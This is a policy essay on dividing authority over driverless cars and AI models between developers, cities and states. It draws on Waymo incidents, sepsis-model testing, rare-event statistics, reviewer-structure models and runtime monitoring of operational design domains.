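| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a working fire, and the city tells the companies to avoid the area; a Waymo then blocks one of the crews | |
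| 5:55 pm | | The company suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | More reports arrive than at any other time that day | The company is parking cars or recalling them |

The city's staff encountered the problem 2 hours and 40 minutes before Waymo says its requests surged. One badly placed car is not much evidence of a failure across the fleet, but the dispatchers' phone calls were better evidence. Between about three and eight o'clock, they called Waymo's line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. By mid-afternoon, the city had a useful warning to give, but Waymo had too few people answering calls to receive it.

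Only Waymo could see how large the problem was. The city counted 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, up from six the previous Saturday. Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though it cautioned that some were ordinary traffic delays. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, at least 63 stops required someone to retrieve the car. Waymo also said on its blog that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis*.

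Waymo's count was also incomplete. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city had documented at least four. Waymo's total also doesn't distinguish a stop that annoyed a few drivers from the one that held up the ambulance.

Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge", but Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Koopman seems closer to the truth, because the city had put signal outages on its list in 2023. But no one outside Waymo, including the city, could have worked out that a queue for remote confirmation would be the weak point. Waymo could have, by comparing the city's list with its own design and asking what would happen when every signal failed together.

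### The Fourth of July and the school buses

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Afterwards, dozens of Waymos were stranded in traffic in the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, and one carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody reported an injury. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the controls for moving the cars manually reportedly "did not work as designed".

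Everyone knew the date in advance, so the city didn't learn of the hazard before Waymo did. The city knew roughly where the crowds would be, and Waymo knew how long its cars could idle before their batteries ran down. Together, these facts would have been a good reason to keep cars with low batteries out of the Presidio that night. Local knowledge also has limits. The city's own transport agency apologised for its bus service that evening, when people queued for half a mile.

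The Austin school district learned from cameras on its buses that Waymo's cars were not always stopping for them. Texas drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, the district listed 19 times since the start of the school year when the company's cars had illegally passed a stopped bus, once while a child was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened in November, after Waymo had told the district that it had updated its software to fix the problem.

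The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. That would have been a temporary limit on operating hours, a standard part of an operational design domain. Waymo declined. In December it recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct the software, and in January the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

Federal regulators were already looking into the fault in October, after a video from Atlanta, so the Austin district did not discover it. But the district could show within weeks that the repair hadn't worked. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, because no car had hit a child.

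Local observers can also show that an incident was less serious than it sounded. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. A spokesperson for the ambulance service told the Texas Tribune (2026) that crews had resolved it quickly and "without a significant impact to patient care", which a vehicle log could not have established.

### A hospital that tested for itself

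The clearest medical example is a single-purpose model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, offered them the model. In Epic's own tests, it scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without. Random guessing would score 0.5.

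In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, which supports the case for local testing. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

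The same hospital had already switched the model off temporarily in April 2020. Covid had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising too many false alarms. The staff who answered the alarms noticed quickly, while a developer looking at an average over many hospitals might have taken months.

The discharge chatbot would be harder to check, because it produces no score the hospital could compare with a later diagnosis. The hospital's staff would have to read a sample of conversations and phone some patients. Most general benchmarks couldn't replace that work, because they don't contain this hospital's discharge letters.

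### Why one city can't measure deaths

These cases favour local actors, but they all concern things that local people could see. Deaths are so rare that a single city may learn almost nothing about them from its own streets.

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and kills nobody. If its true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. The highest rate that is still believable, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings that chance down to 5%:

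*e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

This rule of thumb showed how little California's 50,000-mile test can prove. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death for 3/*n* to fall to that rate.

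A city fleet that covers 5 million miles a year would need 55 years without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. After one year without a death, the city could rule out only a rate above 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate. The assumed mileage is realistic, since driverless cars covered 7 million miles in San Francisco in 2022, according to SFCTA's *Transportation Authority Holds Autonomous Vehicle Hearing*. At that pace, the city would still need 39 years.

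Waymo can pool data from its cities. If each of the 4,488 cars in its November recall drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 15 months. This pooling is the strongest argument for judging centrally whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. A city council that tried to judge this from local deaths would be guessing, and one fatal crash could easily mislead it.

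Even a national fleet can't quickly establish how safe its cars are. Driving the 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%. Their method also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing the software.

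A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it drives a mile, so assessors should ask how much the miles add to that earlier evidence. This approach is more realistic and may shorten the wait, but it doesn't help the city much, because the developer holds the earlier evidence too.

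The same arithmetic applies to the discharge chatbot. Suppose the hospital wants to be sure that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 contains a potentially fatal dosing error. It would need 300,000 conversations without such an error, which would take 30 years at 10,000 a year. A hundred similar hospitals could gather the evidence in under four months if they used the same model in the same way, checked the conversations and shared the results. But nobody is required to organise this, and the developer might replace the model before they finished.

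### Why frequent events favour the city

The central actor's advantage shrinks quickly as events become more common. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a fleet would need fewer than 4 million miles without an injury to show that it matches that rate, so a city fleet that drives 5 million miles a year could do it within a year. No real fleet will have a perfect record, so it would take longer in practice, but probably a year or two rather than the decades needed for rarer events.

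How precisely anyone can estimate a rate depends mainly on how many events they have counted. About 96 events of any kind are enough to estimate their rate to within 20% at 95% confidence. Observing 96 deaths takes billions of miles of driving, but San Francisco's fire department manually logged about half that many obstructions by driverless cars in the first seven months of 2023.

Once a city has enough events of its own, adding those of other cities can make its estimate worse. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks down by city the 68% reduction in crash rates that Waymo's defenders cite. Compared with human drivers in the same places, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. These figures rest on only 64 crashes in all, and the Austin sample was small, so the result doesn't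 show that the cars are dangerous there. Still, a San Franciscan who relied on the pooled figure would expect nearly twice the reduction found there.

Central records also tend to omit these events. The federal reporting system that the institute used covers crashes, so it leaves out a car that blocks an ambulance without touching it. The companies also don't have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so the institute could not calculate their crash rates.

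Where the central record has gaps, people rely on collected anecdotes. A CNN investigation found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos had allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency crews or driven into floods. Waymo told CNN that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). Both statements can be true. A resident who wants to know how often a robotaxi will block the local fire station needs the number of obstructions, which the city partly has, and the miles driven nearby, which Waymo has.

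Many of the 1,593 stops during the power cut, however, had the same cause, so as evidence they are closer to one event than to 1,593. Blackouts of that size are rare in any one city. A developer that operates in ten cities will see more of them and can apply what it learned in San Francisco to the next one. Waymo says it has done this by adding an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power.

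### Oates's theorem and two speed limits

Knowing that a city has better information about its streets doesn't yet show that it should make the rules. The economist Wallace Oates worked out when local rules are better in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). Oates's decentralisation theorem concerns services that governments provide, but it applies equally well to a rule such as a speed cap. It has four conditions:

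- Each locality's choice affects only the people who live there.
- A central government could not provide the service more cheaply.
- The central government has to provide the same level everywhere.
- Each local government chooses the level that is best for its own residents.

If all of these hold, local provision is at least as good as central provision, and better whenever the localities' best levels differ.

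Suppose two cities each want a speed cap for driverless cars. The first has narrow streets and many schools, and its best cap is 25 mph. The second has wide avenues, and its best cap is 35 mph. The loss from a wrong cap is the square of the gap between it and the best cap, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

If each city sets its own cap, the loss is zero. The best uniform cap is 30, which is 5 mph wrong in both places:

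(30 − 25)² + (30 − 35)² = 25 + 25 = 50

Local rules are therefore better unless they cause other losses of more than 50. One such loss is a spillover. Robotaxi companies might avoid the first city's low cap by sending cars through a third town's back streets. Another is duplicated work. If reviewing a company's safety case costs the equivalent of 30, two city reviews cost 30 more than a single state review, and local rules are still better by 20. If a review costs 60, the uniform cap is better by 10.

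The fourth condition assumes that local governments know what is best for them, which deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Suppose each city misjudges its own best cap by 6 mph, perhaps because it doesn't understand how the cars brake. The local rules then lose 36 in each city, or 72 in all, which is more than the state rule loses. In this example, local control is better only if each city's error is less than 5 mph, half the difference between their best caps. If the best caps were closer together, the cities would have to be even more accurate.

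Every town in Texas wants driverless cars to stop for school buses, so local rules on this would gain nothing and duplicate work. But bus schedules and routes vary by district, so a uniform rule for them could do much worse than local ones. Local rules would also gain nothing on the software's ability to recognise roadworks, the issue that led California to close its freeways to Waymo.

The third condition can also fail, because a state can set a cap of 25 in one city and 35 in the other. If it knows both numbers, it can match the result of local control and still review the safety case only once. So the theorem leads back to Hayek's problem of whether local knowledge can reach the state.

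### Passing on the knowledge without the authority

One objection to local control is that a city can tell the developer or the state what it knows and let them decide. Hayek partly allows for this when he says that people's local knowledge is useful only if the decision is left to them or made with their "active coöperation".

By 2023 San Francisco was publishing a live feed of permitted street closures, more than 20 datasets about its streets, and weekly announcements of special events. The federal bill on emergency coordination that San Diego's council endorsed, which Waymo also supports, would add a 24-hour hotline and a national system for sending emergency geofences. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said the city already has many of these things, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

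Sometimes this is enough. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service at 4 am on 23 November 2026, five days after the floods, because more storms were on the way. No agency seems to have ordered the pause, and Mayor Lurie thanked the company for it.

The reply is that a developer has to want to listen, and its willingness depends on what it needs from the city. San Francisco's transport agency told the Commission that collaboration in recent years had been "most robust when a permitting decision is pending". The agency has a stake in this claim because it wants the state to make collaboration compulsory, but its records give the complaint some support. On 8 June 2025, the city sent the companies several messages to avoid an area. Dispatchers then called Waymo's emergency line five times, but the problem was resolved only after the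 mayor sent a text. Six months later, during the power cut, dispatchers were again left on hold and the mayor had to intervene.

Incentives also affect what the developer tells the city. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that after the power cut, Waymo first claimed its count of stopped cars was confidential. Waymo then released the totals voluntarily, but at a hearing in March it declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car. A fire department can't plan for the next blackout without at least rough figures for both. Waymo may have commercial reasons for keeping its staffing private, but a competitor would probably gain little from knowing how long a car was stopped in Grant Avenue.

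Money and reputation give a developer some reason to listen. A stranded robotaxi earns nothing, and pictures of it put off customers. These incentives work best on failures that riders notice. The people in the delayed ambulance were not Waymo's customers that evening, and the company might never have learned of the delay if the city hadn't kept a record.

Someone therefore has to be able to impose consequences for ignoring a warning, though it need not be the city. Emergency officials from Austin and San Francisco have told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that Waymo's behaviour around emergencies is getting worse, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the companies that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and gave them until the end of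 the month to explain how they would fix the problem, as Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported. California is using state power for the same purpose, with a rule in force since that month that companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, but it will still depend on dispatchers to report how long they were on hold.

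## Who may narrow a boundary, who may widen it, and how many must agree

A city whose warnings go unanswered may ask for legal power over the boundary. What it could do with that power depends on who else has a say and how the separate decisions combine.

### The boundary as an overlap

Let *D* be the conditions in which a developer is willing to run its system, *S* the conditions the state allows, and *L* those the local authority allows. The system may run only in conditions that belong to all three sets:

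effective permission boundary = *D* ∩ *S* ∩ *L*

Suppose a robotaxi company will drive on any street in dry weather or light rain, the state allows streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less, and the city excludes the blocks beside its trolley line. The cars may then use the slower streets away from the trolley, as long as it isn't raining hard. The city, the state, or the company can remove another street without the others' consent. But if the city wants driverless cars on a 45 mph avenue to the airport, both the state and the company must agree.

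The last party to agree can seem to have widened the boundary alone. The California Public Utilities Commission's approval opened San Diego to Waymo's paid rides, but only because the company and the DMV had already agreed. A party with no legal power doesn't affect the formula's result. Texas bars its cities from regulating driverless cars, so *L* there contains everything.

Requiring another party's approval can shrink the boundary but never enlarge it. For self-driving cars, the effect grows with distance because a trip needs permission along the whole route. If three neighbouring towns each independently approve a safe service 90% of the time, a trip through all three is legal about 73% of the time.

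### How many reviewers should have to agree

Reviewers sometimes refuse safe settings and sometimes approve unsafe ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed that the structure of an organisation affects which mistakes it makes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

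Suppose each of two reviewers approves 90% of safe settings and 20% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, they approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of safe settings and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unsafe ones. If either can approve a setting alone, it is rejected only when both refuse it, so they approve 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99% of safe settings and 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36% of unsafe ones.

| Rule | Safe settings approved | Unsafe settings approved |
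|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Both of two, who make the same mistakes | 90% | 20% |

The best rule depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does and how many proposals are safe to begin with. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are safe. Requiring a second approval blocks 7.2 more safe settings and 3.2 more unsafe ones, so it is worthwhile if approving an unsafe setting does more than 2.25 times as much damage as refusing a safe one. If 99 of the 100 are safe, it has to do more than 56 times as much damage. A second approval therefore makes more sense when a developer is launching its first freeway service than when it is expanding into its fortieth suburb.

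Requiring two approvals out of three beats a single reviewer on both counts. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same model, concludes that either of the two extreme rules is usually inefficient. A vote among three public reviewers might therefore work better than a chain of vetoes, although the developer would still have to consent separately. Reviews also take time and money, which *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs against the mistakes that reviews prevent.

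The last row of the table matters most for AI systems. If two reviewers rely on the same developer's data and misjudge the same settings, the second always agrees with the first, so the second review adds delay and catches nothing. If they share their mistakes in half of all cases, requiring both to approve lets through 12% of unsafe settings instead of 4%.

A state and a city that both relied on Waymo's safety case would tend to make the same errors. A fire department with its own log of blocked engines would add separate evidence, even if it were a worse judge of driving software. Suppose the state approves 90% of safe settings and 20% of unsafe ones, while the fire department independently approves 80% and 40%. Requiring both approvals would then pass 72% of safe settings and 8% of unsafe ones. The fire department would block more safe settings than a second expert using the state's evidence,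 but it would be a much better check on danger.

None of this helps if a reviewer's objections have nothing to do with safety. Suppose the state approves 90% of safe services and 20% of unsafe ones, and a council protects its taxi trade by refusing half of each. The approval rates would fall to 45% and 10%. Fewer unsafe services would start, but the share of approved services that are unsafe would stay the same.

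General-purpose models differ from cars because a deployer can choose its developer. A hospital whose plan breaks one company's terms can try another, so the developers' usage policies combine like the "either" rule. If five developers each independently permit 20% of unsafe uses, a hospital willing to try them all will find permission for an unsafe use 67% of the time, and almost always for a safe one. Competition between developers therefore improves access but is a poor safeguard, so the law and the hospital's own review have to stop more of the unsafe uses.

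### A central minimum that others may tighten

A central government can set a minimum level of protection and let local actors demand more. American lawyers call this kind of minimum a floor. It sets the widest permitted boundary, and a city or hospital may set a narrower one within it.

A floor is useful because the central regulator may be wrong. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, lists the usual reasons: agencies and legislatures are slow, their information is out of date, and their officials may come to serve the industries they regulate (regulatory capture). A floor leaves other governments free to act in the meantime. But Buzbee (2009) acknowledges that companies then often face several lawmakers and overlapping duties.

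How much local restrictions burden developers of driverless cars depends on what cities may ask for. A developer can load 200 different no-stopping zones into its maps, but it can't sensibly train 200 versions of its driving software. A state could therefore let cities choose from a short list of restrictions, such as no-stopping zones, lower speed caps and restricted hours near schools, and require them to publish their choices in one data format. It would also have to limit the total, because a city that could add restrictions without limit could effectively ban the cars. It might, for instance, let a city close up to 2% of its street miles to driverless cars without state approval.

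A floor works well between a model's developer and its deployers, because a hospital can confine its chatbot to one ward without affecting any other customer. A floor works less well for state laws on models, since a stricter state may require a change that can only be made by retraining the model.

Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen, in *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, propose a "rolling-rule regime" for learning from local differences. Local units set their own targets within broad limits and report how they performed. Regulators pool the reports and periodically revise the minimum standard for everyone. If ten cities mark trolley crossings where robotaxis may not stop, and blockages decrease in most of them, the state can make the rule general. Hospitals could do the same with limits on chatbots, though somebody would have to pay to collect the results.

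### A central maximum

Under a central maximum, or ceiling, local actors may not demand more protection than the centre does. In the overlap formula, they can no longer subtract anything from *S*.

The main benefit of a single national standard is certainty. A company that meets it knows it can operate in every state, and a small developer needn't hire lawyers in each one. When Representative Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 bill that would displace some state rules for AI developers, Representative Scott Peters praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards".

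But a ceiling relies on a single reviewer, as in the first row of the table. That one institution must make the right choice and revise it in time, which is why Buzbee calls a ceiling a "unitary federal choice". If a federal agency wrongly decided that driverless cars were ready for freeway work zones, California couldn't close its freeways to them until the agency reversed its decision.

A ceiling is most reasonable where the answer is the same everywhere and the central regulator has actually examined the question. That could include how well a car recognises cones, or whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A ceiling is a bad way to regulate the streets around a particular school. It is also hard to justify where the central regulator has no rule of its own, because it then blocks local protection without providing any.

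The consumer group Public Knowledge seems to have drawn this distinction in Congress. According to Capitol Releases, it opposed the sponsors' June draft but endorsed the narrower July bill, which preempts state rules only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would address. Bullock (2025) argued during an earlier preemption fight that nobody can divide authority over AI between the states and the federal government "in a single stroke". Dividing it subject by subject is slower, but it lets Congress set a ceiling for one risk and a floor for another.

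In September 2026, the Senate was considering a broader bargain. Negotiators wanted to override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block the release of certain advanced models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. That choice matters because if the developer runs the tests and the government reads the results, the country could end up with one rule, one reviewer and one source of data.

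### Local exclusions that expire

A short local exclusion, like the emergency geofences that California's fire and police services can now send to robotaxi companies, limits the harm from a mistake because it ends soon. If an officer needlessly closes six blocks for three hours, riders lose 18 block-hours of service, compared with 4,320 if the closure lasts a 30-day month. A state can therefore let many people impose short exclusions on little evidence, but not permanent ones.

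The more officials who can order a closure, the more needless closures there will be. If each of ten officials has a 1% chance of ordering a needless closure on a given day, the city will have at least one on almost 10% of days. A city could also turn an exclusion into a ban by renewing it every few hours. Conversely, an exclusion could lapse while the fire is still burning.

A sensible design would require a higher authority to approve each extension. The officer at the scene could close an area for three hours, the fire chief for a day, and the state for longer. Each step would require better evidence because it would close more of the city for more time.

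This method suits cars better than models, because switching off a chatbot doesn't withdraw the advice it has already given. The power is still worth having on a hospital ward. A nurse who notices three odd answers about the same tablet should be able to block that subject until morning without waiting for a committee or the developer.

### The firm writes the plan and the regulator reviews it

A regulator can also divide the work by task. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule tells the firm what equipment or methods to use, and a performance-based rule tells it what result to achieve. Management-based regulation requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them.

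American meat plants identify the hazards at each stage of production and pick the points where they can control them. They set a limit at each point, check it at stated intervals, and decide beforehand what to do if something exceeds it. These limits and planned responses closely resemble an operational design domain (ODD) and a minimal risk condition. But meat plants don't need approval before they start, whereas California's DMV reviews a driverless car's safety case first.

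Coglianese and Lazer think this approach is most justified when firms differ widely or their technology keeps changing, and when the government can't easily measure the results. Both conditions hold for driverless cars, at least when the result being measured is deaths, and even more so for general-purpose models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that regulate the most powerful models through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which is largely the same approach.

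What the government must require depends on the firm's incentives. Let *C* be the cost of making a plan, *M* the firm's gain from carrying it out, and E(*M*) the gain it expects before planning.

| | Carrying out the plan pays (*M* > 0) | Carrying it out does not pay (*M* < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning looks worthwhile: E(*M*) > *C* | No requirement needed | Require the firm to carry out its plan |
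| Planning does not look worthwhile: E(*M*) < *C* | Require a plan | Require both |

Coglianese and Lazer expect the bottom-right case to be the most common. But a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required facilities only to make plans, and in one survey about 80% still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. These were self-reports, though, and the figure includes facilities that carried out only some of their projects.

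The requirement to carry out a plan can discourage firms from looking for problems. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study will uncover a saving of $1 million, which makes the study worth $100,000 on average. Now add a 10% chance that it will uncover a problem the regulator makes the firm spend $2 million to fix. The study now loses $100,000 on average, so the firm is better off not doing it. A developer deciding whether to study how its cars read hand-placed cones faces a similar choice, as does a hospital deciding whether to sample its chatbot's answers. Regulators can reduce the temptation by protecting whistleblowers, punishing false data and taking some measurements themselves.

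Review can also fail because the reviewer doesn't understand the plan. A federal audit in 2002 found that meat inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the expertise to judge these plans. Vague rules add a risk of capture, because a friendly inspector can call almost anything "appropriate". Very detailed rules reduce that risk, but they remove the flexibility that justified letting the firm write the plan.

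In environmental policy, Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, found that these strategies brought real improvements, but thought the gains unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them society's main approach. The US agriculture department combines its meat safety plans with tests for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. A state could likewise keep the safety case for rare harms and add numerical limits for things it can count, such as entries into closed lanes per million miles. For a discharge chatbot, it might limit the share of sampled answers in which a pharmacist finds a dosing error.

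### Who has to prove what

When evidence is scarce, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without killing anyone, its true death rate could still be 3 per 100 million miles by the rule of thumb used earlier, nearly three times the human rate of 1.09. Neither side can then prove its case, whether that is the developer arguing that its cars are as safe as people or a regulator arguing that they are more dangerous, so the side that has the burden of proof loses.

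California puts the burden on the developer of a driverless car to widen its boundary or get a restriction lifted, and on the DMV to impose a restriction. This seems about right, because the developer has most of the evidence and earns the revenue from a wider boundary, while strangers share the risk.

A city that wants to keep a developer's cars off a street permanently should have to give evidence too, because the developer can't prove in advance that they will cause no trouble on each of ten thousand streets. The city can provide that evidence only if it can get the data. For example, if it has counted 40 blocked fire engines and the developer won't disclose its mileage nearby, the decision-maker should assume a mileage that favours the city.

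With models, the burden of proof usually falls on whoever objects to a use. That is the right default for most chatbot uses, but not where a wrong answer could cause serious harm that the user is unlikely to notice, as with a patient reading about blood thinners. In that case, the hospital should have to show that its chatbot works for those patients before putting it into use, and the developer should have to supply what it knows about the model's errors. The Senate draft would apparently require the government to judge a model unsafe before blocking it, and the developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. Without access to the model and the test results, the government would have trouble defending its judgment.

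### Whether liability could replace approval

Under a pure liability system, the developer or deployer chooses the boundary without prior approval and pays for the harm that follows. This makes good use of the developer's knowledge and lets harmless new uses start at once. It would also spare officials from guessing about software they don't understand.

Coglianese and Lazer note that liability by itself sometimes gives firms too little reason to act well, especially for problems such as pollution. Pollution is hard for courts because many people may each suffer a little, often from a source they can't identify. A robotaxi crash is much easier, since there is an injured person, a known car and a detailed log. Blocked traffic is closer to pollution, because hardly anyone would sue over a ten-minute delay behind a stalled Waymo, even if it held up thousands of people.

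The discharge chatbot is an even worse case because patients may never trace an injury to its advice. If one does, the hospital, its software supplier and the developer can each blame the others. Suppose an average injury costs $1 million but only one in ten leads to payment. The companies then expect to pay $100,000 per injury, and have reason to spend no more than that to prevent one. A start-up with $5 million in assets also has little financial reason to care whether it causes $5 million of harm or $50 million.

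Liability could replace approval for most everyday uses of a model, and perhaps for a slow shuttle on a private campus. It can't safely replace approval where the harm is fatal, hard to trace, or larger than the company could pay for.

Lawsuits are still useful when a regulator has approved a boundary. Buzbee points out that they involve different people, with different incentives and other ways of getting information. A plaintiff's lawyer may obtain an internal email that no agency thought to request. If approval protected the company from being sued, it would close off that source of evidence and leave an injured rider to bear the cost of the regulator's mistake.

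## Checking that a driverless car stays within its boundary

Once a developer and the authorities have settled a driverless car's operational design domain (ODD), someone has to check that the car detects when it is leaving the ODD, that it then responds safely, and that the company reports truthfully on both.

### How a car detects the edge

A geofence is the simplest boundary to check. The car works out its position by using satellite signals and matching its surroundings to a stored map, and the route planner can check a whole trip against the permitted area before the car sets off.

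Other conditions change during a trip, so the car has to keep measuring them. Engineers call this runtime monitoring. To judge the weather, a car might use a rain sensor or count the laser pulses that bounce off raindrops. It can look up the road type on its map and confirm it from signs and lane markings. It can also check its sensors, for example by testing whether mud is covering a camera. The monitor compares each reading with the ODD's limit, usually with some margin. A car that stops taking trips when rain reaches 2.5 millimetres an hour might not resume until the rain falls below 2, so that it doesn't keep stopping and restarting service.

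A car's sensors can be accurate and still fail to detect a danger. A rain sensor, for example, doesn't measure how deep the water is around the next bend. A Waymo drove into flood water in April 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines...* (2026).

### A test with 232 road conditions

A long ODD may contain hundreds of conditions, and training a separate detector for each is slow. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could detect these conditions without special training. If they can, a developer could add a condition by describing it in words.

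The researchers, most of them at Volkswagen, collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, types of weather and signs that are hard to read. Each photograph had one label. Each model's score was its recall, the share of photographs for which it named the labelled condition.

| Model | Recall, all conditions | Recall, weather only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% |
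| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% |

GPT-4o scored 40% when it received all 232 conditions in a single list, but 73% when five specialised prompts each told it to reason step by step. It did worst, at 22%, when it had to identify the type of road first, because a mistake there ruled out correct answers later. A monitor whose other limits depend on the road type could have the same problem.

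On a second set of photographs, which showed fewer kinds of objects and more common ones, Gemini found 97.7% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92.2%, and 18% of its detections were wrong. False alarms matter because a car that stops for no reason in dense traffic creates a hazard.

False alarms are hard to avoid when a car rarely leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Suppose one mile in 1,000 is outside the ODD, and a monitor catches 99% of those miles but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Over 100,000 miles, it would catch 99 of the 100 miles outside the ODD and wrongly flag 999 others, so about 91% of its alarms would be false.

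Ünal and colleagues concluded that 73% was too low for a model to be a car's only ODD sensor, but good enough to help people audit a route beforehand. Newer models would probably do better, and a real car has video and laser sensors rather than just single photographs. But most of the photographs showed clear daytime scenes, so the test was easier than driving at night.

### Why a construction zone is harder than a map edge

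A construction zone has no fixed edge on the map, so the car has to interpret the cones it sees. Cones can close a lane, protect wet paint or sit on the shoulder to be collected. At 65 mph, the car travels about 95 feet for every second it takes to work out what the cones are for.

A monitor can also share errors with the car's driving software. A geofence doesn't depend on the software that interprets the scene ahead, but a monitor for construction zones usually does. If that software classifies a closed lane as open, the monitor will probably do the same, and the car's log will show an ordinary drive. A company that counted only the boundary exits its cars had detected would leave out the most dangerous ones.

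A car could use a road agency's list of planned closures to treat each closed zone as a temporary edge of its map. The list would be wrong whenever a crew started early or closed a different lane. But its errors would differ from those of the cameras, so a car that used both would miss fewer closures.

### Whether the car responds safely

The right response depends on where the car is, since stopping may be safe on a wide shoulder but not on a railway crossing. Sometimes the car has to leave its ODD to obey the police. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of officers directing a driverless truck off a freeway onto a route outside its ODD, where it may need to reach a minimal risk condition.

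The final rule, in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires the truck's remote staff to follow such directions. If the detour conflicts with the truck's legal height, length or weight, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone checks the route. The truck may use an alternate route when safety requires it to keep moving, but not just to deliver cargo on time.

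California's best evidence on how cars respond is its new immobilisation report, which covers driverless cars that stop and need someone to intervene. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the report to record how long the car was stopped, how it was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks, or was one of several immobilised cars from the same company within 50 metres. The report should be useful to San Diego's transit agency, which worries about robotaxis on its trolley tracks.

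The report probably leaves out cases where a car blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself. Over 96% of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco power cut ended that way.

A car may also get out of trouble only because a remote worker helped it. Senator Markey's office (March 2026) published an investigation into these workers and complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" among the companies. Without figures on remote help, an outsider can't tell whether the car or a person handled a difficult junction.

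### What California stopped counting

California used to require companies to report every disengagement, which is when a test car leaves autonomous mode. The number was easy to misread because a company could lower it by testing on quiet roads or by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

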